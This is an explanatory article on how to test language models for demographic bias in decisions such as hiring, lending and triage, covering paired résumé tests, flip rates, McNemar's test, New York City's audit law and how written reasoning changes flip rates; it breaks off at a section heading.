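# Testing language models for demographic bias in multi-step decisions

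## What is tested and how a group difference is measured

Organisations use language models, or propose to use them, to screen job applicants, recommend loans and sort hospital patients by urgency. Testing for demographic bias means checking whether such decisions change when a person's race, gender or other demographic trait changes and the rest of the case stays the same. Researchers developed this method by testing human employers and classifiers, which are programs that give one answer to each input. The method is harder to apply to language models because they often reach a decision in several steps.

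In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on hiring decisions. A model receives a job description and a résumé, writes out its reasoning, and answers yes or no to an interview. The researchers then resubmit the résumé with one line changed, so that "Allison Kelly (She/her)" becomes "Allen Kelly (He/him)". In a similar test of university admissions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected an applicant named Christopher Taylor and described his SAT score of 1130 as a "significant hurdle". It admitted Christina Taylor, who had the same grades, score and activities, and described the SAT as a possibly inaccurate measure of potential.

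In the simplest multi-step setting, a model writes out its reasoning, also called chain of thought, before giving its decision. In a series of linked stages, each stage works on the output of the previous one. For example, one model call might summarise a résumé and a second might score the summary. Several agents, meaning models set up to take actions or exchange messages, may discuss a case and decide together. A system that makes repeated decisions may also keep a memory of them, so one applicant's rejection can affect the decision on the next applicant.

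*Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes human hiring, too, as a cumulative series of small decisions, from sourcing and screening to interviews and evaluation. Anyone testing such a series has to choose where the demographic signal enters and which decision to measure. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) defines the disparity at one component as how much its action changes when the component is rerun with everything held constant except the demographic signal that enters there.

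### The paired test

A paired test submits the same case at least twice, changing only a signal of group membership such as a name. The method comes from field experiments on people. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used audit studies to find out how minority home buyers and renters fared. Later studies sent matched Black and White actors to job interviews. These studies were limited because training could not make two people identical and the actors knew what the study was for.

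Fictitious written applications avoid both problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Half carried distinctively White names such as Emily Walsh, and half carried distinctively Black names such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers chose the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not read them as Black, even though the birth records showed them to be distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names.

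Each employer usually received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and a random draw decided which of the two at each level would carry a Black name. Over thousands of applications, the two sets of names therefore appeared on equally good résumés. But one employer's choice between two applicants could not isolate the effect of the name, because their résumés also differed. *Testing discrimination in practice* is not quite right to describe these résumés as pairs identical except for the name.

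Testers can give a language model a pair of résumés that are identical except for the name. Each call is separate, so unless the system has a memory, the model has no record of the first résumé when it processes the second. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 such pairs to each of fourteen models, with education, work history, age and gender the same within every pair. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) applies the design to emergency departments, changing the patient's gender and first name but keeping the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same.

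### What a name signals besides race

An employer who reads "Latoya" may infer that the applicant is from a poor family as well as Black, and the test cannot show which inference affected the decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to examine this problem. Among babies with the White female names in their study, 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% for the Black female names. If employers were reacting to class, names associated with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks than other names of the same race and gender. In all four race and gender groups, these names tended to draw fewer callbacks, but none of the correlations was statistically significant, and the test was weak because each group had at most nine names.

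Birth records also don't show what a name suggests to an employer, who acts on that impression whether or not it is true. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022), 11,530 respondents judged 1,000 names across five surveys. They assumed that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. One survey included the person's degree, as a résumé would. Respondents still placed Black names lower, although the difference shrank when the degree came from an Ivy League university. So the qualifications on a résumé probably weaken the class signal in a name without removing it.

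Testers who even out class by choosing names from better-off families lose some of the race signal. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia, and less educated Black mothers names like DaShawn and Tanisha. Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black. Names also differ in other ways. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) found that ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, which is a good reason to use many names per group. Morla and colleagues treat any difference in their results as a response to everything a name conveys.

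Some designs test the parts of the demographic signal separately. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a version that keeps the name Keisha and changes only "female" to "male", and another that replaces Keisha with Aaliyah. Both are Black female names, so a change in the decision between them cannot be a response to race or gender. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compares names with a plain demographic label at the top of the CV. The label removes doubt about which group is meant, but few real CVs have one, and it may make the test easier for a model to recognise.

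### Flips, gaps and ratios

Suppose a tester submits *n* pairs, each with one version for group A and one for group B. A pair can end in two yeses, in two noes, in a yes for the A version only, or in a yes for the B version only. Let *b* be the number of pairs with a yes for A only, and *c* the number with a yes for B only. These *b* + *c* pairs are the flips. Three measures follow:

- flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*
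- rate gap = A's rate of favourable decisions − B's rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*
- impact ratio = one group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

The flip rate counts every changed decision, whichever group it favours, while flips in opposite directions cancel in the rate gap. The "four-fifths rule" uses the impact ratio. Raghavan and Kim (2024) note that developers often cite this rule as a measure of compliance with US anti-discrimination law.

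Take 1,000 pairs with 60 flips. The flip rate is 6% however the flips divide, but the rate gap depends entirely on the division.

| Flips favouring A / B | Flip rate | Rate gap | McNemar's χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 6% | 0 points | 0 | 1 |
| 45 / 15 | 6% | 3 points | 15.0 | about 0.0001 |

The last two columns come from McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and asks whether the flips lean to one side more than chance would explain. If group membership had no effect on the direction of a flip, each one would be a fair coin toss. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. A count of 45 lies 15 above the average, or 3.9 standard deviations, and the test statistic is the square of that distance:

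χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 60 = 15

Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 10,000 tries. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more conservative version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring. It gives a statistic of 14.0 and a p-value of about 0.0002.

The test does not use the 940 pairs without a flip. Its result depends on how large the imbalance between the two directions is relative to the total number of flips, so the same rate gap can be strong or weak evidence. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs had flipped, 115 one way and 85 the other, the rate gap would still be 3 points, but χ² would fall to 4.5 and the p-value would rise to about 0.03.

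The impact ratio also depends on how many pairs have two yeses. With 300 of them, the 45/15 split gives selection rates of 34.5% and 31.5% and a ratio of 0.91. With only 30, the rates are 7.5% and 4.5% and the ratio is 0.60. The same flips produce a 3-point gap in both cases, so a selective employer can have an alarming impact ratio despite a modest rate gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 3.2-point gap corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.67.

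In real data, too, two models can differ much more in flip rate than in rate gap. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model and the oldest in their study, and counted 953 pairs in which only the White-named profile got a yes and 443 in which only the Black-named one did. This gives a flip rate of 5.8% and a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped on 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%, with a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Its flip rate was more than two and a half times that of GPT-3.5-turbo, but its gap was only about 40% larger in size.

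McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each job posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which put the GPT-3.5-turbo gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points. Testing fourteen models also raises the risk of a false positive, so a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0036.

### What a balanced set of flips can mean

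A 30/30 split has two different explanations. One is run-to-run noise, the variation in a model's output when it gets the same input again. A model whose decisions on borderline résumés vary between runs will flip on some pairs whatever the names are. To measure this noise, *EQUITRIAGE* submitted 500 unchanged cases twice to one of its models, and *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* re-scored unchanged CVs in several independent runs.

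Noise can account for much of the shift in a score after a name swap. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared how far scores moved when the name changed with how far they moved when only the random seed changed, across 57,808 matched groups. Of the cases where a new name produced an unusually large shift, between 72% and 88% also shifted that much under a new seed, compared with about 20% if the two had been unrelated. Name swaps mostly moved cases that were already unstable, so a single flip, even one as striking as Christopher and Christina Taylor's, is weak evidence of bias by itself.

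Measuring disagreement takes extra care when a test has more than two groups. Morla and colleagues submit each profile under six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. Their main analysis compares the model's scores. For yes-or-no decisions, they prefer the ordinary flip rate between two groups to the share of profiles on which the six decisions are not all the same. That share rises with the number of groups even when names have no effect. Suppose a model's decisions are random, with a 10% chance of yes. Two submissions of the same profile will disagree 18% of the time, while six will fail to agree 47% of the time. Using the 18% as the noise baseline for the 47% would therefore show a disparity about two and a half times the noise when none exists.

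A balanced split could instead come from two real preferences that offset each other. A model could favour group A among strong candidates and group B among weak ones, and have a rate gap of zero. The résumé experiment showed a related pattern, though not a balanced one. Callbacks for White names rose from 8.5% for weaker résumés to 10.8% for stronger ones, while callbacks for Black names rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%. Checking for offsetting preferences means breaking the flips down by application quality, which takes a large sample.

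### Why paired tests need no correct answers

Audits of classifiers often use two other standards. Here, Ŷ is the decision (1 if favourable), G is the group (0 or 1) and Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays.

- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)
- Equalised odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = *y*) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Demographic parity is a rate gap of zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it permits a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor if repayment rates differ between the groups. They propose equalised odds instead, which requires the two groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay and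 equal approval rates among people who would default.

The second objection doesn't apply to a paired test, because both groups consist of the same résumés. The first still applies because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the gap, which is a reason to report the flip rate as well.

Equalised odds can be measured only when Y is known. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer never sees the work of the people it rejects. *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this the selective labels problem and notes that it hampers even the decision maker's own checks. Invented applicants have no outcome at all. Standard fairness software is also little help. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that such software assumes labelled data from a real population and does not natively handle pairs.

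A paired test avoids this problem by comparing two of the model's own answers. The right decision on the Kelly résumé is the same for Allison and Allen, provided gender has no bearing on the job. If the two answers differ, one of them is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which. However, the test does not measure accuracy, and a model that rejects everybody has a flip rate of zero. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, but that includes the 83% who called nobody back.

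### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

Bias in the descriptive sense is a systematic shift in decisions caused by some feature of the input. In the normative sense it is wrongful discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues state that they mean only the first. Using the same procedure, they found that several models favoured female candidates and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B accepted résumés with Spanish-language skills 4 percentage points more often. In one flipped pair, the job was an IT post at Meta that did not require Spanish. The same preference would be sensible when hiring a teacher for a bilingual school. The statistics would look the same in both cases, so judging whether the preference is wrongful requires knowing what the job involves.

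Paired tests measure the descriptive kind. How strongly the result supports a charge of discrimination depends on what else is known. Bertrand and Mullainathan argued that their results came close to establishing discrimination. They reasoned that employers who ranked résumés with randomly assigned names without regard to race would have treated both groups alike, so race must have been a factor, which matches the legal definition of discrimination. They also considered a different mechanism, in which employers aim for a certain share of Black interviewees and already have many Black applicants, but thought it unlikely because the gap was about the same in occupations that attract very different numbers of Black applicants.

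Whether a gap is wrong is also a moral question, which neither its direction nor the number of flips can settle. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. An employer trying to make up for past exclusion might disagree.

A model that produces no flips can still treat a group unfairly. *Testing discrimination in practice* argues that most audit studies are best understood as tests of blindness, meaning that they test whether the decision maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. A model that marked down every applicant from a poor neighbourhood could do great harm to one racial group without producing any flips, because both versions of each résumé have the same address.

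## Audits of a single answer

A paired test uses invented cases, whereas the standard audit of a classifier uses real people's records and compares how often the classifier selected members of each group.

### From a score to an impact ratio

The hiring software of pymetrics, described in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), is a simple example of the procedure. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks, and the software stores their results as numbers. For each job, a model turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 become "recommend" and scores below 0.5 become "do not recommend". The same numbers always give the same score, so each application has one fixed input and one answer.

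The auditor groups the applicants by self-reported race or sex and calculates each group's selection rate, here the share the model recommended, and its impact ratio. The four-fifths rule, which dates to US federal guidelines of 1978, flags a ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues follow the agency that enforces employment discrimination law and count a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant.

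McNemar's test does not apply here, because the two groups consist of different people. The auditor compares two separate proportions:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group of interest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sizes, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

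Two invented examples in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) each show a gap that meets only one of the two conditions, so neither is adverse impact by the two-part standard. In the first, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but *z* is 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. In the second, 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants and 16 of 32 Black applicants score above the median on a tool that rates "culture fit". The ratio is 0.78, which fails the rule, but *z* is only 1.1.

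The pymetrics models use only game results, so a paired test that swaps the name on an application would never change their decision. Comparing selection rates can still reveal a gap between groups, however it arises from the data. But the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from real differences between the people who applied.

### What New York City requires

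New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires some employers to get an audit of this kind. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

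The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer then publishes the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each category and the source of the data. The employer must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The department's question-and-answer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law does not require employers to take any specific action, whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

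For tools that produce a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a gap at the employer's cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio drops to 0.66.

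In a small category, a single selection can determine whether the ratio falls below 0.8. In the city's résumé example, the only combined category below 0.8 is Native American women, with 7 selected out of 17 and a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why.

Audits must normally use data from the tool's actual use, and auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. An auditor could presumably submit invented résumés, as in a paired test. Both groups would then have the same qualifications, so the impact ratio would not mean the same thing as one calculated from real applicants.

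The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets that description, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this has limited the law's effect. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a later client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm, WilmerHale, expects the department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive.

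### A hiring algorithm examined job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 3.4 million applicants who sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. The company's researchers had earlier reached a similar result.

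US guidelines apply the test to each job, so the researchers repeated it for every position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.32%. These figures are corrected for testing hundreds of positions, some of which would fail by chance. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%.

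| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had matched the most-selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the discrepancy between per-job and pooled results with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants seek each job. The tool recommends 60 Black and 40 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.

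In the real data, about three-quarters of applications from Black applicants went to positions without adverse impact against them, which raised the pooled ratio. This dilution is more likely to be the main cause than opposite biases cancelling out, because only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

An audit under Local Law 144 could miss the same pattern. The city lets several employers pool their data, and under its guide they can do so even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring impact separately for each position.

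The researchers also expect their count to be too low, since only 40% of applicants reported their race and many positions had too few applicants to test. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory tool would have served the employers as well. A 2025 executive order has also brought adverse impact under scrutiny as a basis for liability.

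The study also found a second kind of harm, which comparing groups would not reveal. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who scores badly for one job tends to score badly for similar ones. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Because the models are repeatable, the researchers could also run 939 applicants through 495 models, including some for jobs they had never applied for, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them.

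### One prompt, one answer

The simplest paired test of a language model sends one prompt for each version of a case and records one answer to each. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) applied this test to Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision. Without prompts designed to reduce bias, the model tended to favour women and non-White people over White men. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An et al., 2025) had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models also scored women higher, but they gave Black men lower scores than White men with similar qualifications.

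The two studies therefore found opposite effects for Black men. They used different models and tasks, and even asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them can change the result. A study of eleven models, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, had results closer to those of Tamkin and colleagues. The models rated women and racial minorities a few percentage points higher than White men with identical application materials. The researchers turned to paired tests because impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

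Medical audits from late 2026 show how much a result depends on what the tester compares. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Human clinicians undertreat pain in Black and other minority patients, and earlier researchers had found treatment differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of acute pain and added 50 clinician-written cases from the existing Q-Pain dataset. They gave each case eight patient identities, covering four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated race and sex, and others replaced the racial label with a name.

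In the six new cases, the model had to give a pain score from 0 to 10, then a class of painkiller, then a one-sentence rationale. Because the rationale came last, it could not have influenced the decision. In a pilot, the cases also included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. The researchers removed the patient's rating because a copied score can't vary with race.

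Each identity was compared with a White man on the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain scores was 0.17 points. A more lenient correction, applied separately within each set of seven comparisons, left six significant results, all favouring Black patients. In one configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, Black patients were offered an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than the White man.

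The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain scores and weaker for opioid offers. The researchers could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in Q-Pain scores, but only differences of more than about 16 points in the rate of opioid offers. Their own six cases could not have produced a significant result in the larger study. The test randomly reverses the direction of each case's difference and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for seven comparisons raises that to 0.22.

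Run-to-run noise explains most of the changes in answers. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer more often than resubmitting the same prompt with a new random seed, but by a median of only half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model gave the White man the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses, and another did so in 93%.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects, but on a different measure. They asked ten open models to assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. For each of 352 real cases, they recorded the model's answer, then added one line about the patient, such as race, insurance or need for an interpreter, and asked again. They instructed the model to ignore such facts.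 Demographic lines changed the urgency level in 4.6% of submissions to the most stable model and 71.7% to the least stable one they kept.

Those percentages measure how often a model's answer changes when a label is added to a case. They are not flip rates between two groups, because a model could react to every racial label in the same way and still have a high rate of change. Results for one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, illustrate the difference.

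| Line added | Moved to more urgent | Moved to less urgent | Net move towards more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.1% | 8.8% | −1.7 points |
| Black | 8.5% | 10.5% | −2.0 points |
| Hispanic | 8.8% | 6.8% | +2.0 points |
| Speaks English | 4.8% | 14.2% | −9.4 points |
| Needs an interpreter | 17.0% | 8.8% | +8.2 points |

The labels "White" and "Black" each changed the urgency level in more than 15% of cases, but their net effects were almost the same. Language made a much larger difference of 17.6 points, with patients who needed an interpreter moving towards greater urgency and English speakers towards less. Aljohani and colleagues call the shift for non-English speakers conservative because those patients are seen sooner, but it also moves other children down the queue.

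The most stable of the ten models was a version of the same model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases. A stable model might be ignoring everything after the original description, so they also added facts that should change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the further-trained model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 85.8% of cases for the original model. A check like this is worth adding to any paired test.

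### Models that return a decision without text

The closest modern counterpart to a classifier is the System One decision model, as its developers call it. It takes a description and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The first, a commercial model called Jev, appeared in September 2026, and companies already use it to score job candidates. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested Jev, seven other decision models and four ordinary language models on three existing bias benchmarks. The benchmarks contain questions about social groups, not applications from individuals, so the results show stereotyping rather than a gap in hiring rates.

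One benchmark, BBQ, includes questions that the accompanying passage leaves open. A passage may mention a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood, for instance, and the question asks which group uses drugs. The right answer is "can't answer". For these questions, the benchmark's bias score works out as:

bias score = 100 × (1 − abstention rate) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The stereotyped share is the proportion of answers other than abstentions that fit the stereotype. A model that abstained 99.5% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer in every other case would score only 0.5 out of 100. Jev abstained at that rate and its scores were close to zero, but its probabilities leaned towards the stereotype in all eleven categories of the benchmark. Asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it put 64% on abstaining, 36% on the judge and nothing on the cook. If an employer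 removed the option to abstain, that hidden preference could decide the answer.

Across all the models and categories, 97 of 143 bias scores differed significantly from zero, and 94 of those followed the stereotype. Some models showed large biases. For example, Clef, an open decision model, scored 52 on questions about age.

The researchers also asked every BBQ question twice, with two of the answers swapped the second time. Jev changed its choice in at most 2.1% of cases in any category, and Von, a model built to ignore the order, never did. The smallest ordinary language model changed its choice in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the category. Run-to-run noise was much too small to explain this, since repeating the audit with the questions in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of decisions.

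A model can look unbiased when it is responding to the order of the sentences and barely to their content. In another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the model is given two sentences and asked whether the first is more stereotypical. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it gave the stereotypical sentence a probability of 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average over the two orders is 0.50, the same as for a perfectly neutral model.

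Earlier audits of Jev had produced conflicting results. Mozo Quesada and colleagues mention a vendor's test that found shifts when pronouns were swapped, and an independent test that found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios. They attribute part of the conflict to how each test presented its questions. The list of answers and its order are therefore part of the input, even for a model that generates no text, and a tester has to vary them or hold them constant.

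### What these audits take for granted

An employer can compare the final selection rates of a system with any number of steps. Finding which step caused a gap is harder, because the methods above rely on four assumptions that may not hold in a multi-step system.

- **The group signal enters in one place.** In a single prompt, the tester can see every word that reveals race or gender and change it. In a chain, the first stage may write "she" into a summary, or leave out the name altogether, and an agent may look the applicant up online. The tester then has to track the signal through every stage, and gaps at successive stages may multiply.

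- **The output is repeatable.** A pymetrics score never changes for the same input, but one of the ten triage models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, and the researchers dropped it from the audit. More steps create more chances to diverge. If each of four model calls independently has a 5% chance of giving a different output on a second run, the chance that at least one differs is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

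- **No text comes between the input and the decision.** A classifier goes straight from numbers to a score. A model that reasons first writes text that becomes part of the basis for its own decision. That text may dwell on a weakness for one applicant and excuse it for another, so a test of the final answer measures the combined effect of the name and everything the model wrote after reading it.

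- **Inputs do not depend on earlier outputs.** A pymetrics applicant's game results stay the same for 330 days, whatever the models have recommended in the meantime. An interviewing agent chooses its next question in light of the last answer, and a screener with memory carries one decision over to the next applicant. Once the two versions of a case receive different questions, they are no longer identical except for the name.

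## The same model with and without written reasoning

Researchers can separate the effect of written reasoning from that of the name by asking the same model the same question about the same pairs twice. The model writes out its reasoning in one run and answers immediately in the other. Any change in the flip rate or the rate gap then comes from the reasoning or from the method of switching it off.

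Some commercial models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off. Open reasoning models write their reasoning between two markers, so a tester can insert both markers with nothing between them, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. With a model that has no built-in reasoning, testers usually add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which also changes the input slightly. Other studies compare a reasoning model with a separate model that answers directly, but the two also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning.

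### Flips that reasoning creates and resolves

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, applied this design to three open reasoning models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They took 5,000 real records from each of three public datasets and asked a yes-or-no question about each person:

- Adult (US census records): does this person earn more than $50,000 a year?
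- COMPAS (criminal defendants): will this person reoffend within two years?
- Credit (credit card customers): will this person default on the next payment?

A program turned each record into a short description, then produced a second version that differed only in one trait and any pronouns that depended on it. The trait was sex in Adult and Credit, and race in COMPAS, where the only labels were "White" and "Non-White".

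Each pair therefore produced four answers, two with reasoning and two without. The researchers kept a pair only if all four answers were a clear yes or no, which left 41,404 of the 45,000 pairs. Nearly all the excluded pairs came from R1-Distill on COMPAS, because the model refused to answer for most defendants without reasoning.

| | No flip with reasoning | Flip with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **No flip without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 (created) |
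| **Flip without reasoning** | 620 (resolved) | 68 |

Reasoning raised the flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%, creating more than five times as many flips as it resolved. Created flips outnumbered resolved ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The researchers checked this with McNemar's test, this time using it to compare created with resolved flips rather than flips favouring one group with flips favouring the other. In every combination, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tries.

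The rate gaps changed much less, and in no consistent direction.

| Model | Dataset | Flip rate, without → with reasoning | Size of rate gap, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Adult | 2.1% → 7.9% | 1.2 → 0.6 points |
| Qwen3 | COMPAS | 2.9% → 6.9% | 1.0 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3 | Credit | 0.5% → 2.1% | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| QwQ | Adult | 3.2% → 9.0% | 2.1 → 0.4 |
| QwQ | COMPAS | 0.3% → 7.0% | 0.3 → 3.7 |
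| QwQ | Credit | 2.5% → 12.0% | 2.1 → 2.6 |
| R1-Distill | Adult | 2.0% → 13.3% | 0.8 → 0.6 |
| R1-Distill | COMPAS | 0.3% → 12.5% | 0.3 → 3.7 |
| R1-Distill | Credit | 0.2% → 9.7% | 0.0 → 1.4 |

The gap grew in four combinations, shrank in four and stayed the same in one. An auditor who looked only at QwQ's rate gaps would conclude that reasoning made the model fairer about income and less fair about reoffending.

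All three models descend from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the researchers ran a smaller test on Google's gemma-2-27B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which they prompted to reason. In that test, reasoning created 614 flips and resolved 82.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Pan and colleagues adapted a method that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 to find where in the reasoning the two versions of a case diverge. Lanham's group cut a model's reasoning off early and made the model answer, to test whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer.

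Pan's group divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts of equal length. They gave the model the case and the first part only, closed the reasoning, and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They then did the same with the first two parts, the first three, and so on up to all ten. For a pair with versions A and B, the measure after *k* parts is:

gap after *k* parts = probability of yes for A − probability of yes for B

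Among the created flips, the average size of this gap was 0.024 without reasoning and 0.835 after all ten parts. Typically, one version kept its original answer while the other moved steadily towards the opposite answer. Among the resolved flips, the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.022. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly makes the model more confident, and so can push two versions of a case to the same answer or to opposite ones.

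Part of this pattern follows from how they sorted the pairs. A created flip is by definition a pair that starts with the same answer and ends with different ones, so its gap has to grow. The high confidence at the end is also unsurprising, since by then the text may already state a conclusion. The ten cuts add the path between the two ends, but that path doesn't show whether individual pairs change gradually. An average over thousands of pairs will rise smoothly even if each pair jumps suddenly at a different point.

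The method is more informative about a single pair, where it can show which passage changed the answer, but not why the passages differ. By the second part, the two versions differ in reasoning as well as labels, so the gap combines both effects. Putting one version's reasoning after the other version's description would help separate the two effects.

### How many flips to expect by chance

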